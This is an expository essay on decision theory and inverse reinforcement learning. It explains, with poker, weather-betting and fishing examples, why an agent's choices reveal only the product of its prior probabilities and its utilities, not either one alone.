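# Inferring an agent's utility function and prior together: why behaviour reveals only their product

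## Beliefs, utilities and what counts as behaviour

In expected utility theory, an agent weights the value of each possible result of an action by how probable it thinks that result is, then takes the action with the highest total. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often use the theory in reverse, to try to infer what someone believes and wants from what they do. This inference usually has more than one answer, because beliefs and wants produce each choice together, and a change in one can cancel a change in the other.

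Xavier O'Rourke devised a simple poker example of the difficulty, which the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong wrote up. Alice and Bob are the last two players in a round of Texas hold'em. Alice has four tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the one pair of cards that would give him a straight flush. Bob has raised. Alice has no money left to raise again, so she can either call and compare hands or fold and give up the pot.

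She might think she almost certainly has the better hand, because the exact pair Bob needs is rare. Or she might think he probably holds that pair, because he has been betting so confidently. She might also want money, or she might want Bob, who will be in a better mood later in the evening if he wins. If she wants Bob, she wants to lose as much to him as she can.

| | Alice thinks her hand is better | Alice thinks Bob's hand is better |
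|---|---|---|
| Alice wants to win money | call | fold |
| Alice wants to lose money to Bob | fold | call |

If she calls, two of the four cells are ruled out, so an observer learns something about the combination of her belief and goal. But both beliefs and both goals still appear in the remaining cells, so the observer knows no more about her belief or her goal separately than before she moved.

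Armstrong's follow-up post, *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, turns the table into a few lines of code. The program takes a weighted average of two estimates of Alice's chance of winning, one from the cards and one from Bob's manner. It calls if all the weight is on the cards and it is set to call when the average is above one half. It also calls if all the weight is on Bob's manner and it is set to call when the average is below one half. Someone who can read the code can tell these programs apart, though Armstrong warns that much still depends on whether the part labelled as an estimate of Bob's hand really tracks Bob's hand. Decision theorists count the calling and folding as behaviour, but not the code.

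In another post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong agrees that in practice we could work out Alice's goal by watching her for longer, for example to see how she responds when Bob flirts or what she does when she glimpses his cards. But he thinks this works because people bring many assumptions about how humans behave. Without them, an agent could want Bob and still act in every situation exactly like one who wants money. This argument depends on allowing agents who pursue their goals irrationally. If Alice maximises expected utility and her goal stays the same, the glimpse does settle what she wants: if she sees that she will win and calls, she wants the money. The harder question is what stays hidden about an agent who makes no mistakes, and stating it exactly requires some definitions.

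### States, acts and expected utility

A *state* is a full description of whatever the agent is uncertain about. The poker hand needs only two states, one in which Bob's cards are weak and one in which they are strong. An *outcome* is what the agent ends up with, here winning the showdown, losing it, or having folded. An *act* is an option that yields a definite outcome in each state. The statistician Leonard Savage built his theory of subjective probability on these three concepts in 1954, and Gaifman and Liu, in *Context-dependent Utilities*, describe his acts as functions that assign a consequence to each state. Calling assigns "win" to the weak state and "lose" to the strong one, while folding assigns "folded" to both.

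The agent's *prior* $p$ gives each state a probability before the agent observes anything. Its *utility function* $u$ gives a number to each outcome, and the number may also depend on the state. An umbrella is worth more in the rain than in the sun, and utility that varies in this way is *state-dependent*. The expected utility of an act $f$ is then

$$EU(f)=\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s),s).$$

Suppose Alice wants money and gives probability 0.9 to Bob's cards being weak. Winning is worth 1 to her, losing −1, and folding 0 whatever Bob holds. Calling then has expected utility $0.9\times 1+0.1\times(-1)=0.8$. Now suppose she wants to lose, so that winning is worth −1, losing 1 and folding still 0, and that she gives probability 0.1 to Bob's cards being weak. Calling again has expected utility $0.1\times(-1)+0.9\times 1=0.8$. In both cases she prefers calling to folding by the same margin.

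Alice need not calculate any of this. According to the encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory*, rational decision makers act as if they maximise expected utility, even if they don't have the concept. Decision theorists call the pair $(p,u)$ that fits an agent's preferences a *representation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cites several philosophers who argue that these probabilities and utilities need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires. An older view, which *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) recounts, holds that only preference can be observed and that "belief" has a meaning only inside the model, so there is nothing further for the representation to match. Even on that view, it matters whether the model gives one pair or many.

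### Why utility has no natural zero or unit

Some of the "many" are harmless because they differ only in the scale and zero point of the utility function. If we replace $u$ by $v=au+b$, for any positive number $a$ and any number $b$, every act's expected utility changes from $EU(f)$ to $a\,EU(f)+b$ because the probabilities sum to one, so the order of the acts stays the same. For example, if we halve the money-loving Alice's utilities and add one half, winning is worth 1, folding 0.5 and losing 0. The expected utility of calling rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of folding from 0 to 0.5, so she still calls.

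Choices can reveal only what every such rescaling preserves, namely the ratios between differences in utility. Alice should call exactly when her probability of winning exceeds

$$\frac{u(\text{folded})-u(\text{lose})}{u(\text{win})-u(\text{lose})},$$

and this is one half on both scales. The direction of the scale also survives, because $a$ has to be positive. Turning a wish to win into a wish to lose multiplies the utilities by −1, so the poker puzzle is not an artefact of units.

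Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, fixes the arbitrary zero and unit of utility in the usual way, by setting the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. Helzner's agents are noisy. They choose better options more often, and a parameter $\alpha$ sets how reliably they do so. The frequency of their errors can't reveal the true unit of utility, because multiplying all utilities by $a$ and dividing $\alpha$ by $a$ gives exactly the same frequencies. Fixing the zero and unit by convention therefore loses no information.

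### Identifiability, and having too little data

A quantity is *identifiable* from a type of data if unlimited data of that type would determine it uniquely. In the standard definition for parametric models, given in *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020), different parameter values must produce different distributions of the data. Let $D(p,u)$ be everything that an agent with prior $p$ and utility function $u$ would reveal through unlimited observations of a given type. The pair is identifiable from that type of data if no other pair gives the same $D$, apart from those that only change the zero and unit of $u$. A *redefinition* is a joint change of $p$ and $u$ that leaves $D$ unchanged. In the poker hand, reversing Alice's goal while exchanging the probabilities of the two states is a redefinition relative to data on whether she calls, so those data do not identify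 her prior and utility function.

The phrase "of that type" matters because whether a quantity can be identified depends on the type of data available. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018), a survey of how econometricians use the term "identification", starts from what one could know given "unlimited amounts of whatever type of data we have", and asks whether that is enough. This question comes before estimation, since no statistical method can recover a quantity that even unlimited data of that type would not determine. If Alice is dealt the same hand a thousand times, with the same beliefs and goals, the observer learns no more than from the first deal.

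Scarce data cause a different problem, which more observation does fix, though sometimes very slowly. Helzner simulates agents with known beliefs and utilities and tries to recover both from their choices. When the agents face only uncertain prospects, a shift in beliefs and a compensating shift in utilities leave the choice probabilities almost unchanged. Adding choices between lotteries with stated probabilities makes the utilities identifiable in principle, but with the total number of choices held equal, it narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1%. So no amount of data helps if that kind of choice provably can't separate belief from utility, but even when it provably can, a realistic sample may be too small.

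### Three kinds of behavioural data

Results about what behaviour reveals differ mostly because they assume the observer knows different things about the agent's behaviour. The weakest assumption here is that the observer knows one optimal policy. A stronger one is that the observer knows how the agent ranks every policy available in one problem. Savage assumed the most, a ranking of every conceivable act. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact way to compare such sources. If an observer can compute one data set from a second, then any two agents that the second cannot distinguish, the first cannot distinguish either. The second therefore rules out every candidate agent that the first does, and possibly more.

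Their results come from inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem formally in 2000 and acknowledged then that many goals fit the same actions, as Skalse and Abate (2024) recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the standard setting, the agent moves between situations and receives a numerical reward at each step. Its utility is the total reward, with later rewards discounted. (This literature calls the situations "states", but the agent can see which one it is in.) The observer knows the true probabilities of moving from one situation to another and assumes the agent does too, so only the rewards have to be inferred. An observer who also has to infer the prior therefore faces at least as much ambiguity as these papers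 find.

**One optimal policy.** A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or its probabilities, after each *history*, the sequence of its actions and observations so far. Suppose an agent picks the first of three jobs. It would make the same choice whether the jobs were worth 10, 9 and 0 to it, or 10, 1 and 0, or 10, 0 and 9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that even a policy that shows every optimal action in every situation fixes the rewards only up to changes that keep those same actions optimal. An analyst can assign any long-run values to the situations, and then make each inferior action worse by any amount. Someone who only watches the agent act learns less than the whole policy, because they see what it does only in the situations it reaches, and a good policy may avoid most situations.

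**A ranking of all policies in one problem** contains everything in the previous kind of data, because the best policy is at the top. It also shows which job comes second. If it includes policies that randomise, it shows roughly how far behind the second job is. For example, an agent that values the jobs at 10, 9 and 0 prefers the second job to a coin toss between the first and third, while one that values them at 10, 1 and 0 prefers the toss. In the poker hand, the ranking adds nothing, because Alice has only two options and any mixture of them ranks between the two.

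Skalse and Abate (2022) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other. One is multiplication by a positive constant, which only changes the unit. Another, *potential shaping*, picks a number $\Phi(s)$ for each situation and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Along any path, the discounted additions sum to a term that depends only on the starting situation, which no policy can change.

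The remaining change, which matters more here, shifts reward between an action's possible results while keeping the average the same. Suppose that an action leads to one of two situations with probability one half each, and that the rewards for arriving are 4 and 0. Rewards of 2 and 2, or of 0 and 4, would produce the same ranking of policies, because every policy that takes the action takes both chances together, so only the average affects the comparison. An observer who knows the probabilities perfectly still can't tell which result the agent hopes for.

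An agent's mistakes can partly substitute for a ranking. If the agent errs less often when more is at stake, and the observer knows precisely how the frequency of errors depends on the stakes, then the observer can infer from the frequencies how much worse each inferior action is. Skalse and colleagues show that under one standard model of such errors, the policy determines the rewards up to potential shaping and the averaging just described. The observer learns much more this way than from a flawless policy, but only if the model of error is right.

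**A ranking of all conceivable acts.** In Savage's theory, any assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act, whether or not it is available. With two states and three outcomes, there are $3^2=9$ acts for Alice to rank, but only two are available at the poker table. Of the other seven, one wins the showdown whatever Bob holds and one always loses it. The Alice who wants money values these at 1 and −1, and the Alice who wants to lose values them at −1 and 1, so her preference between them shows which Alice she is. Once that is known, her call reveals which hand she thinks is better. A bet that wins against strong cards and loses against weak ones would not tell the two Alices apart, because both value it at −0.8.

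If each state describes how the world would respond to whatever the agent might do, the policies in any one problem are some of these acts. The ranking of all acts therefore includes the ranking of those policies, along with comparisons that no policy could set up. These extra comparisons help even when the probabilities are common knowledge. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that ranks every lottery over whole sequences of events, rather than only the lotteries that some policy produces. The values 4 and 0 can no longer be traded for 2 and 2, because the observer can now compare one arrival directly with the other. The ranking determines the total reward of every sequence that can occur, up to the choice of zero and unit.

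Some acts in Savage's sense are impossible. In poker, four tens can't beat a straight flush, so nobody could watch Alice choose an act with that outcome. Philosophers call this the problem of nonsensical acts, and some consider it the main problem with Savage's result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes. Researchers still assume that preferences over Savage's acts can be observed. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), for example, a robot learns what a person wants from such preferences.

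The ranking of all nine acts separated the two Alices only because each Alice valued winning the same amount whatever cards Bob held. If the value of winning can vary with Bob's cards, even this full ranking reveals at most the product of probability and utility in each state.

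## Why choices reveal only probability times utility

Rosa sells ice cream and earns almost nothing on wet days, so an extra dollar is worth three times as much to her in rain as in dry weather. She thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.25. Dan has a steady salary. He thinks the probability is 0.5, and a dollar is worth the same to him in any weather. Suppose both can bet on tomorrow's weather, for stakes so small that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. If a bet pays $x$ dollars in rain and $y$ dollars in dry weather, with losses as negative numbers, its expected utility is

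$$\text{for Rosa: } 0.25\times 3x+0.75\times 1y=0.75(x+y),$$
$$\text{for Dan: } 0.5\times 1x+0.5\times 1y=0.5(x+y).$$

Both rank every bet by $x+y$. They will take a bet that wins 3 dollars in rain and loses 2 in dry weather, and refuse one that wins 2 and loses 3. An observer who measured their beliefs by offering different odds would find that each switches sides at even odds, and would probably infer that both give rain a probability of 0.5.

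Anyone who thinks the probability of rain is $q$ will bet like Rosa and Dan if a dollar is worth $(1-q)/q$ times as much to them in rain as in dry weather.

| Probability of rain | Value of a dollar in rain, relative to a dollar in dry weather |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.25 (Rosa) | 3 |
| 0.5 (Dan) | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1/9 |

If the observer knows nothing about how the value of money depends on the weather, the bets only rule out probabilities of exactly 0 and 1.

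### Trading probability against utility

The same trade works for any number of states and any kind of outcome. Take an agent with prior $p$ and utility function $u$, and choose any other prior $p'$ that is positive in the same states as $p$. In each of those states, define a new utility function by

$$u'(x,s)=\frac{p(s)\,u(x,s)}{p'(s)}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $p'(s)$ gives $p'(s)u'(x,s)=p(s)u(x,s)$. The two pairs therefore agree on the product for every outcome in every state, and when we add up the states, every act $f$ has the same expected utility:

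$$\sum_s p'(s)\,u'(f(s),s)=\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s),s).$$

For example, if we give Rosa a prior of 0.5, the formula makes a dollar worth $0.25\times 3/0.5=1.5$ to her in rain and $0.75\times 1/0.5=1.5$ in dry weather. These are Dan's utilities in a different unit.

The new pair preserves each act's expected utility as well as the ranking of acts, so even Helzner's noisy agents would make the same mistakes equally often under either pair. Letting the agent randomise doesn't help the observer either, because the expected utility of a randomised act is an average of the expected utilities of the acts it mixes, which are the same under both pairs.

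A prior over $n$ states of positive probability has $n-1$ numbers that can vary independently, and choices determine none of them. Wakker (1987) points out in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility* that multiplying the utilities in each state by a suitable factor can offset any change in the probabilities that keeps them positive.

Savage proved that an agent who satisfies his axioms has exactly one prior, but his proof assumes that a given outcome is equally valuable in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that the axioms don't imply this assumption, and that infinitely many priors fit the preferences of an agent who obeys them. Rosa obeys them, and Savage's theorem would give her a prior of 0.5. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler keep Savage's framework but drop the assumption. Their axioms lead to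 an expected utility in which an outcome's value depends on the event, and the probabilities are no longer unique.

If there are infinitely many states and $p'$ shrinks much faster than $p$ from one state to the next, $u'$ can be unbounded even though $u$ is bounded. Requiring bounded utilities can therefore rule out some of the alternative priors. But it still allows every $p'$ for which the ratio $p/p'$ is bounded, and there are infinitely many of these.

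### What a full ranking settles

A ranking of acts can reveal at most the product of probability and utility, and whether it reveals even that depends on how many acts the agent ranks. Suppose someone can hold a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, a ticket that pays a dollar if it stays dry, both tickets or neither. They like having both best, then the rain ticket alone, then the dry ticket alone, then neither. We can infer that probability times utility is larger for a dollar in rain than for a dollar in dry weather, but not how much larger. It could be two or five times as large, since either ratio gives this order.

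We can remove this slack with finer comparisons, for example by letting an act assign a lottery with stated chances to each state. A ticket might then pay a dollar if it rains and a coin lands heads. With acts like these, we can prove that the ranking determines the product almost completely.

Let $m(x,s)=p(s)u(x,s)$ be the product, and suppose another pair $(p',u')$, with product $m'$, gives the same ranking of all acts. Assume there are finitely many states and outcomes and that the agent isn't indifferent between all acts. Then there is a best act $f_1$ and a worst act $f_0$.

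Take any act $g$. For some number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the agent is indifferent between $g$ and a lottery that gives $f_1$ with chance $\alpha$ and $f_0$ otherwise. Expected utility averages over the chances in a lottery, so

$$EU(g)=\alpha\,EU(f_1)+(1-\alpha)\,EU(f_0).$$

The second pair represents the same preferences, so it has to make the agent indifferent at the same $\alpha$:

$$EU'(g)=\alpha\,EU'(f_1)+(1-\alpha)\,EU'(f_0).$$

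Both expected utilities increase linearly with $\alpha$, so $EU'(g)=a\,EU(g)+b$, where $a>0$ and $b$ are the same for every act $g$.

Now change what $g$ yields in a single state $s$, from $x$ to $y$, and leave the other states alone. $EU$ changes by $m(y,s)-m(x,s)$ and $EU'$ changes by $m'(y,s)-m'(x,s)$. The second change must be $a$ times the first:

$$m'(y,s)-m'(x,s)=a\,[\,m(y,s)-m(x,s)\,].$$

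This holds for every pair of outcomes, so within each state $m'$ can differ from $a\,m$ only by a constant. Calling that constant $b_s$, we get

$$p'(s)\,u'(x,s)=a\,p(s)\,u(x,s)+b_s.$$

The scale factor $a$ is the same in all states, but the constant $b_s$ can vary by state. Any pair that satisfies this equation also gives the original ranking, because it turns $EU(f)$ into $a\,EU(f)+\sum_s b_s$. The equation therefore describes exactly the redefinitions that a full ranking of acts allows.

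Wakker states this result first for lotteries and then without them, for outcomes that vary continuously, such as amounts of money. The second version requires at least three states in which the outcome matters. It also requires that the agent's preference between two acts doesn't depend on what happens in states where both acts give the same outcome, a condition that is part of Savage's *sure-thing principle*. With only two states, this condition is too weak to guarantee that an act's overall value is the sum of its values in the different states.

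Without lotteries, an observer can use money in one state to measure the value of money in another. Suppose someone is indifferent between receiving 10 dollars in dry weather and nothing in rain, and receiving 9 in dry weather and 2 in rain. They are also indifferent between 10 in dry weather and 2 in rain, and 9 in dry weather and 5 in rain. Losing the same dry-weather dollar is offset by a rise from 0 to 2 in rain in the first case and from 2 to 5 in the second. The two rises therefore add equally to the product of probability and utility, which the observer has learned without mentioning any probabilities.

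Although choices reveal only the product of probability and utility, they still reveal relative utilities within a single state, because the state's probability multiplies every utility equally and cancels when we take ratios. The observer can therefore learn whether someone's second dollar in rain is worth as much to them as the first, or only half as much. But when the observer compares a dollar in rain with a dollar in dry weather, they can't tell how much of the ratio comes from probability and how much from utility.

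Because of the constants $b_s$, Rosa's bets also can't show which weather she wants. Suppose she hates rain, and her utility from having $x$ dollars when it rains is $3x-100$ rather than $3x$. With her prior of 0.25, every option, including not betting, is now worth 25 less to her, so she bets as before. Even an observer who knew her prior couldn't tell from her bets whether she was hoping for rain, because none of the bets changes the weather.

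### States in which no outcome matters

A state is *null* for an agent if changing what an act yields there never makes the act better or worse. Wakker calls a state essential if it isn't null. A state can be null because the agent gives it probability zero, or because the agent doesn't care what they get in it, even if they think it quite likely.

Suppose tomorrow has a third possibility, a storm that kills Rosa. If she has nobody to leave money to, she won't pay a cent for a ticket that pays a million dollars if the storm comes. Someone who thought the storm was impossible wouldn't pay for the ticket either. We could raise Rosa's probability for the storm from 0 to 0.3, shrink her other probabilities to make room, and adjust her utilities in rain and dry weather to compensate, without changing any of her choices.

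An alternative prior $p'$ can fit a given ranking exactly when it is positive in every state that isn't null. If $p'(s)$ were zero in such a state, no finite utility could restore the product. In a null state, $p'(s)$ can take any value, but if it is positive, the new utility must be the same for all outcomes in that state. So someone's bets can reveal that they consider rain possible, but not that they consider it impossible.

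### Watching the agent learn

Perhaps an observer could separate belief from utility by waiting for the agent to learn something. Evidence changes what people believe but, at least in the standard theory, not what they want. If Rosa's bets change after she hears a weather forecast, the change must come from her beliefs.

It does, but it is the same change that we would see in Dan. Let $L(e\mid s)$ be the probability of receiving a signal $e$ in state $s$, and suppose that everyone knows these numbers. By Bayes' rule, the agent's new probability for $s$ is $p(s)L(e\mid s)/P(e)$, where $P(e)$ is the overall probability that the agent gave to the signal. The expected utility of an act after the signal is then

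$$EU(f\mid e)=\frac{1}{P(e)}\sum_s L(e\mid s)\,p(s)\,u(f(s),s).$$

As before, the prior and the utility function enter the sum only through their product. The signal multiplies that product by $L(e\mid s)$, which is the same for every agent. $P(e)$ varies between agents, but for any one agent it divides the value of every act equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking of acts.

Suppose that a forecaster predicts rain before 80% of wet days and 20% of dry ones, and has just predicted rain for tomorrow.

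| | Rosa | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain before the forecast | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Probability of rain after the forecast | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| Value of a ticket paying a dollar in rain | 1.71 | 0.8 |
| Value of a ticket paying a dollar in dry weather | 0.43 | 0.2 |
| Ratio of the two values | 4 | 4 |

Their beliefs have changed by different amounts, but each now values a rain ticket at four dry tickets, so they still agree about every bet.

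More forecasts don't help. Suppose ten forecasters with the same record and independent errors all predict rain. Rosa's odds on rain are now about 350,000 to 1 and Dan's are about 1,050,000 to 1. Their bets still don't isolate their utilities, even though both are practically certain of rain, because Dan's odds are still three times Rosa's, as they were at the start. That factor of three still cancels the extra value she places on money in rain.

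Letting Rosa and Dan bet on the forecast itself doesn't reveal their probabilities either. Before it arrives, Rosa thinks the probability that a single forecaster will predict rain is 0.35 and Dan thinks it is 0.5, yet both would bet on it at even odds. Rosa thinks the forecaster is less likely to predict rain than not, but if rain is predicted, the next day will probably be wet, and she will need the money more. An observer could tell 0.35 from 0.5 if they knew how often such forecasts really predict rain, and that the bettor knew it too, but the bets don't contain that information.

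The price they would pay for the forecast doesn't distinguish Rosa from Dan either. Suppose each can choose one free ticket. Without the forecast, Rosa's ticket is worth 0.75 to her. If she can follow the forecast, it is worth $0.25\times 0.8\times 3+0.75\times 0.8\times 1=1.2$, so the forecast adds 0.45. A dollar that she receives whatever the weather is worth 1.5 to her, so she would pay up to 30 cents for the forecast. For Dan, the forecast raises the ticket's value from 0.5 to 0.8, and a dollar received whatever the weather is worth 1, so he would also pay up to 30 cents.

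### Rubin's weights

The statistician Herman Rubin reached the same product by a different route in a 1987 paper whose title includes the phrase "the non-separability of utility from prior". According to Wechsler (1991), in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*, Rubin was looking for a consistent alternative to the Bayesian rule of maximising expected utility. He made as few assumptions about rational choice as he could and still derived that rule, but he could not derive a prior separate from the utility function.

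Rubin's theory starts from choices rather than preferences. For each set of available actions, it specifies which actions, or random mixtures of them, the agent would choose. One axiom requires the agent to choose something whenever there are one, two or three actions. Another requires, roughly, that the choice stay the same if we remove only actions the agent didn't choose. A third, which Rubin calls the "nature isn't against you" axiom, applies when chance will decide which of several problems the agent faces. It requires the agent to decide what to do in each problem independently of the others.

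Together with two technical axioms, about infinite sets of actions and about continuity, these give the agent a utility function for choices in which the state is already certain. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as usual. A sixth axiom, equivalent to the sure-thing principle, extends the theory to choices in which the state is uncertain. The agent then maximises a weighted sum

$$U(f)=\sum_s w_s\,U_s(f(s)),$$

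in which $U_s$ is the utility function for state $s$. (With infinitely many states, the sum becomes an integral.) The weights $w_s$ needn't add up to one, so they aren't necessarily probabilities.

If Rosa already knew that it would rain, her choices would show that she wants more money and values each dollar as much as the last. They wouldn't show whether a dollar was worth 1 or 3, because there would be no dry-weather dollars to compare it with. So we could set $U_s(x)=x$ in both kinds of weather. To reproduce her bets, we would then need weights of $0.25\times 3=0.75$ for rain and $0.75\times 1=0.75$ for dry weather. Dividing both by their sum, 1.5, gives 0.5 and 0.5, which look like probabilities but are Dan's beliefs, not Rosa's.

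Rubin compared this with making decisions for a group. If we replace the states with people, the formula above adds up different people's utilities, and a larger weight means that someone counts for more. Economists have long doubted that one person's utility scale can be compared with another's. Rubin argued that moving from a certain state to an uncertain one is formally the same as moving from one person to a group, so if different people's scales aren't comparable, utility and prior can't be separated either. The analogy explains well why axioms about choice can't separate the two. It is less convincing as an argument that the agent has no separate utility and prior, since Rosa will live through whichever weather comes, and she may be able to tell us that she would miss a dollar more on a wet day.

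Rubin thought that a person who follows his axioms has a true utility function but doesn't know what it is, and that working it out exactly might take an infinitely fast computer. On his view, Rosa's answer about her prior is one more estimate, and it might be wrong. Bruno de Finetti, one of the founders of the theory of subjective probability, thought that a prior is simply what the person believes, which they can't fail to know. If he was right, we could just ask Rosa for her prior.

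Both Rubin's argument and the proof above rely on a randomising device, such as a roulette wheel, whose chances the agent already accepts. Wechsler reports that some critics objected to bringing in probabilities before the theory has derived any. The reply, which he takes from Peter Fishburn, is to count the random mixtures as additional actions. The dispute makes little difference to anyone who wants to recover the prior, because lotteries with agreed chances give the observer more information than bets on the weather alone, yet even then the observer can't separate probability from utility.

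The physicist E. T. Jaynes also noted that decisions depend only on the product of probability and utility, in the comments at the end of *Decision theory, historical background* (2012), a chapter of his textbook *Probability Theory*. Statisticians usually work with losses rather than utilities, but the same result holds. Suppose an engineer has to estimate the strength of a beam and wants to minimise the expected loss from errors. Doubling the prior probability that the beam is weak, relative to the other possibilities, has the same effect on the best estimate as doubling the loss from every error the engineer could make if it is weak. Anyone who sees only a cautious estimate can't tell whether the engineer thinks weak beams are likely or thinks errors about them are especially harmful.

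### When the product gives the wrong advice

Rubin didn't think this should worry the decision-maker. An agent can maximise the weighted sum without dividing the weights into beliefs and values, and still behave exactly as a Bayesian should. This is right for the agent's own choices. The product is also enough for an observer to predict how the agent will bet, including after new evidence.

The product of probability and utility is not enough for someone who knows more than the agent and wants to help. Suppose an adviser knows that the true chance of rain tomorrow is 0.4 and wants to tell Rosa and Dan which ticket to take. The adviser should keep their utilities and replace their priors with the true chance.

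| | Value of the rain ticket | Value of the dry ticket | Better ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa's utilities | $0.4\times 3=1.2$ | $0.6\times 1=0.6$ | rain |
| Dan's utilities | $0.4\times 1=0.4$ | $0.6\times 1=0.6$ | dry |

Rosa and Dan have always made the same choices, but they need opposite advice. If the adviser assumed Rosa was like Dan and told her to bet on dry weather, her ticket would be worth half as much to her as a bet on rain. Rosa should bet on rain if its chance is above 0.25, and Dan should do so if it is above 0.5, so they need opposite advice whenever the true chance lies between those values. Each person's threshold equals the chance of rain they already believed in.

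New evidence never made Rosa and Dan disagree, because evidence multiplies the prior. They go on betting alike after seeing the same evidence, even though they end up with different probabilities. The adviser's probability replaces the prior instead. To move from 0.25 to 0.4 through evidence, Rosa would have to see something twice as likely in rain as in dry weather, while Dan, to move from 0.5 to 0.4, would have to see something only two-thirds as likely in rain as in dry weather. Accepting the same probability therefore affects them as different evidence would, and they stop betting alike.

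Predictions fail in the same way when the agent moves somewhere new. Suppose Rosa and Dan both move to a town where everyone knows it rains on 40% of days, and that how much each of them needs money in wet and dry weather stays the same. Rosa will now bet on rain and Dan on dry weather, which nobody could have predicted from their bets at home.

The opposite problem arises for people who want to combine an agent's beliefs with their own goals. Suppose a farmer trusts Rosa's judgement about the weather and will cover his hay if she thinks the chance of rain is above 0.4. If he reads her bets as though money meant the same to her in all weather, he will conclude that she puts the chance at 0.5 and cover the hay, when she actually puts it at 0.25. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* gives the example of an investor who wants to know what a property expert believes about future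 house prices. She wants to use the expert's beliefs to make her own decision, not to predict whether the expert will buy a house, so she needs to separate those beliefs from the expert's utilities.

The same paper describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and who thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. She would value extra money more if he recovered, because they could spend it together. If it would be worth three times as much to her, the products are $0.1\times 3=0.3$ for recovery and $0.9\times 1=0.9$ for no recovery, and she will bet as though the chance of recovery were $0.3/(0.3+0.9)$, or 25%. Anyone who took 25% to be her real belief would think her much more hopeful than she is.

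Researchers who study political polarisation can make this mistake with whole groups. Suppose that Democrats and Republicans all think each party has a 50% chance of winning the next presidential election, but that each person would enjoy money one and a half times as much if their own party won. Members of each group will then bet as though their own party had a 60% chance of winning. An experimenter who treats these bets as beliefs will wrongly conclude that the two groups' estimates of each party's chances differ by 20 percentage points.

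## Environments as measures on sequences of actions and observations

Rosa and Dan can't influence the weather, and they find out whether it rained no matter how they bet. Most agents act more than once, and their observations depend partly on their earlier actions. We can still split the probability of such an agent's sequence of actions and observations into factors from its policy and factors from the environment.

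Nadia owns a small fishing boat. Each morning she can go to sea or stay in port. If she goes, she brings back a good catch or a poor one, and if she stays, she learns nothing about the fish. Suppose she goes on the first day with probability 0.5 and, after a good catch, stays in port the next day with probability 0.1. She believes that a trip yields a good catch with probability 0.8. The history "go, good, stay, nothing" then has probability

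$$0.5\times 0.8\times 0.1\times 1=0.04.$$

The factors 0.5 and 0.1 describe how Nadia chooses, while 0.8 and 1 describe how she thinks the world responds. In general, let $a_t$ be the action at step $t$, $o_t$ the observation that follows it, and $h_{<t}$ everything before that step. We can collect the two kinds of factor separately:

$$\pi(h)=\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_{<t}),\qquad \mu(h)=\prod_t \mu(o_t\mid h_{<t}\,a_t).$$

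The probability of the history is $\pi(h)\mu(h)$, which for Nadia is $0.05\times 0.8$. *Exploration Potential* (2016) also defines policies and environments as conditional probabilities that together generate a probability measure over infinite histories. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) writes the measure for a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ as $\nu^\pi$.

If Nadia plans for $T$ days and $U(h)$ is the utility of a complete history, a policy is worth

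$$V(\pi)=\sum_h \pi(h)\,\mu(h)\,U(h).$$

Here $\mu$ is the environment Nadia believes in, which may differ from the real one. It affects a policy's value only through the product $\mu(h)U(h)$, just as Rosa's prior affected the value of a bet only through its product with her utilities.

### One measure for everything the agent believes

For a single day, the numbers $\mu(h)$ are 0.8 for "go, good", 0.2 for "go, poor" and 1 for "stay, nothing". They add up to 1 for each action, because an environment only gives the probabilities of observations once the agent has acted. Over both actions they add up to 2, and with $k$ actions and $T$ days the total is $k^T$, so they are not yet a probability distribution over histories.

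To get an ordinary probability measure, imagine that Nadia tosses a fair coin every morning to decide whether to go. The three one-day histories then have probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. In general, a uniformly random policy gives each history the probability

$$\lambda(h)=\frac{\mu(h)}{k^T}.$$

This measure contains all the information in $\mu$. For example, the probability of a good catch on a trip is the probability of "go, good" divided by the probability of "go", or $0.4/0.5=0.8$. Random choice gives every action a positive probability, so every history that the environment makes possible has a positive probability too. We can therefore also recover the value of any other policy by multiplying the probability of each history by $k^T\pi(h)$. The policy "always go" doubles the weight of the two histories in which Nadia goes and gives zero weight to the one in which she stays.

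Nadia may not be sure which environment she is in. Suppose she gives probability 0.8 to the sea being rich this season, so that each trip yields a good catch with probability 0.9, and 0.2 to its being poor, so that each trip yields one with probability 0.4. If $w_\nu$ is the weight she gives to environment $\nu$, the value of a policy is

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\sum_h \pi(h)\,\nu(h)\,U(h)=\sum_h \pi(h)\,\xi(h)\,U(h),\qquad \xi(h)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(h).$$

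Nadia's policy depends only on what she has seen, so $\pi(h)$ is the same whichever environment is real. We can therefore move the sum over environments inside, which replaces her prior over environments with a single environment $\xi$, the *mixture*.

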